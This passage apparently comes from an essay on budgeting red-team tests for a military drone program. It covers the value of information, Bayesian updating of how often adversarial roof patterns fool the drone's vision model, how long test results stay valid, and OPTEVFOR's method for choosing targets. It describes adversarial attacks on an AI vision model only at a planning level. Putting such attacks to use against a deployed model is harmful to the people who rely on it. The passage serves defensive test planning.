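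This also means the 40-day plan overrates difficult tests. With a *d* of 0.6, the ground-station test is worth 1.9 units, not 5.5. Security Decision Science's online tutorial *Value of Information for Security Decisions* shows a similar drop for a company worried about data theft. Perfect foresight would be worth about $86,000, but a penetration test that catches 75 percent of real problems, with a 10 percent false-alarm rate, is worth about $26,000. Even that figure is too high, because the tutorial treats the test as a partial forecast of whether a theft will happen, and a penetration test can't predict whether anyone will attempt one.

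A program can estimate *d* by having someone outside the test team plant a few weaknesses and counting how many the team finds. The estimate applies only to that team. An intelligence service with two years might get in where five testers failed in ten days, so the test report should state the testers' time, access and skill instead of calling the ground station secure.

Some attacks work only part of the time, so testers have to update an estimated success rate. One simple method treats the original estimate as if it came from a few imaginary flights. Suppose the group expects a roof pattern to work on 30 percent of flights and counts that guess as 1.5 successes in five flights. After ten real flights with no successes, the new estimate is 1.5 out of 15, or 10 percent. If the group had given its guess the weight of 20 flights, the new estimate would be 20 percent. Because the weight affects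 the result, the group should choose it before the test.

Ten failed attacks with one pattern are weaker evidence about other patterns, because models can be very sensitive to small changes in input. Tests that use only published patterns also provide little evidence about patterns an enemy designs for this particular model.

Each result should change only the scores it bears on, so a test that began with a white card shouldn't change the estimate of access. But one result can change the scores of several attacks. If the team got into the ground station with a stolen password, the group should raise its estimate of access for every attack that relies on staff passwords.

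Test results also go out of date. OPTEVFOR's *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025), from the US Navy's operational test command, says a retest may be unnecessary if the program has not corrected the known problems, no change has opened a new attack path, and no new threat has appeared. The drone's ground station might meet those conditions for a year. The vision model changes every few months, so the results for roof patterns become outdated sooner.

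### How red teams choose, and whether scores help

The same handbook gives the most detailed public account of how planners choose a military red team's targets. Planning starts at least nine months before the test. A planner studies the mission, lists the components that could harm it if they failed or gave false data, and asks the system's experts what would happen in each case. OPTEVFOR tells planners to list too many components at this stage rather than too few. The planner then traces paths from possible entry points to each component, and judges each component by its importance to the mission and the effort an attacker would need.

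Planners and red-team members turn the ranking into test objectives that fit the available time. The number of objectives isn't fixed, and the red team decides how to carry out each one as it discovers weaknesses. The method doesn't include a formula for the value of a test, so a planner who follows it could choose to test an important, easily attacked component even if everyone already agrees that the component needs fixing.

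No published study appears to have tested whether scored plans find more serious weaknesses in military AI than an experienced red-team leader would find by judgment. Happe and Cito (2023) studied how twelve security professionals work, but their study was exploratory and qualitative and did not compare plans. They describe a chronic shortage of such testers, which makes the lack of evidence matter more.

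The closest comparison is about choosing defenses. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) compared a mathematically optimal choice with the choices of several language models. At one moderate budget, the optimal choice scored 5.43 and the best language models scored 4.82. The gap was smaller at tight and generous budgets, perhaps because a tight budget leaves few choices and a generous one covers most needs. The drone program has 40 of the 55 days that all its tests would take, so a formula might help it. But language models also did the grading, and a formula that beats language models may not beat an expert.

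Research on ordinary software suggests that a test plan should not rely on one measure of efficiency. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats automated testing and human red teams as substitutes, so a defender should use whichever costs less per discovery. *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, which covers three health-record systems, found that automated penetration testing discovered the most vulnerabilities per hour, but systematic manual testing found the most design flaws and no technique found every type of vulnerability. A drone program that chose tests by discoveries per day would favor automated scans and could miss a flaw in how the contractor checks its labels.

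The program could collect some evidence itself by asking the red-team leader to write a 40-day plan before seeing any scores. The team would run the tests that appear in both this plan and the score-based one, then divide the remaining days between tests that appear in only one. A single program would have too few tests to settle the question, but the Pentagon could pool the results from several programs.
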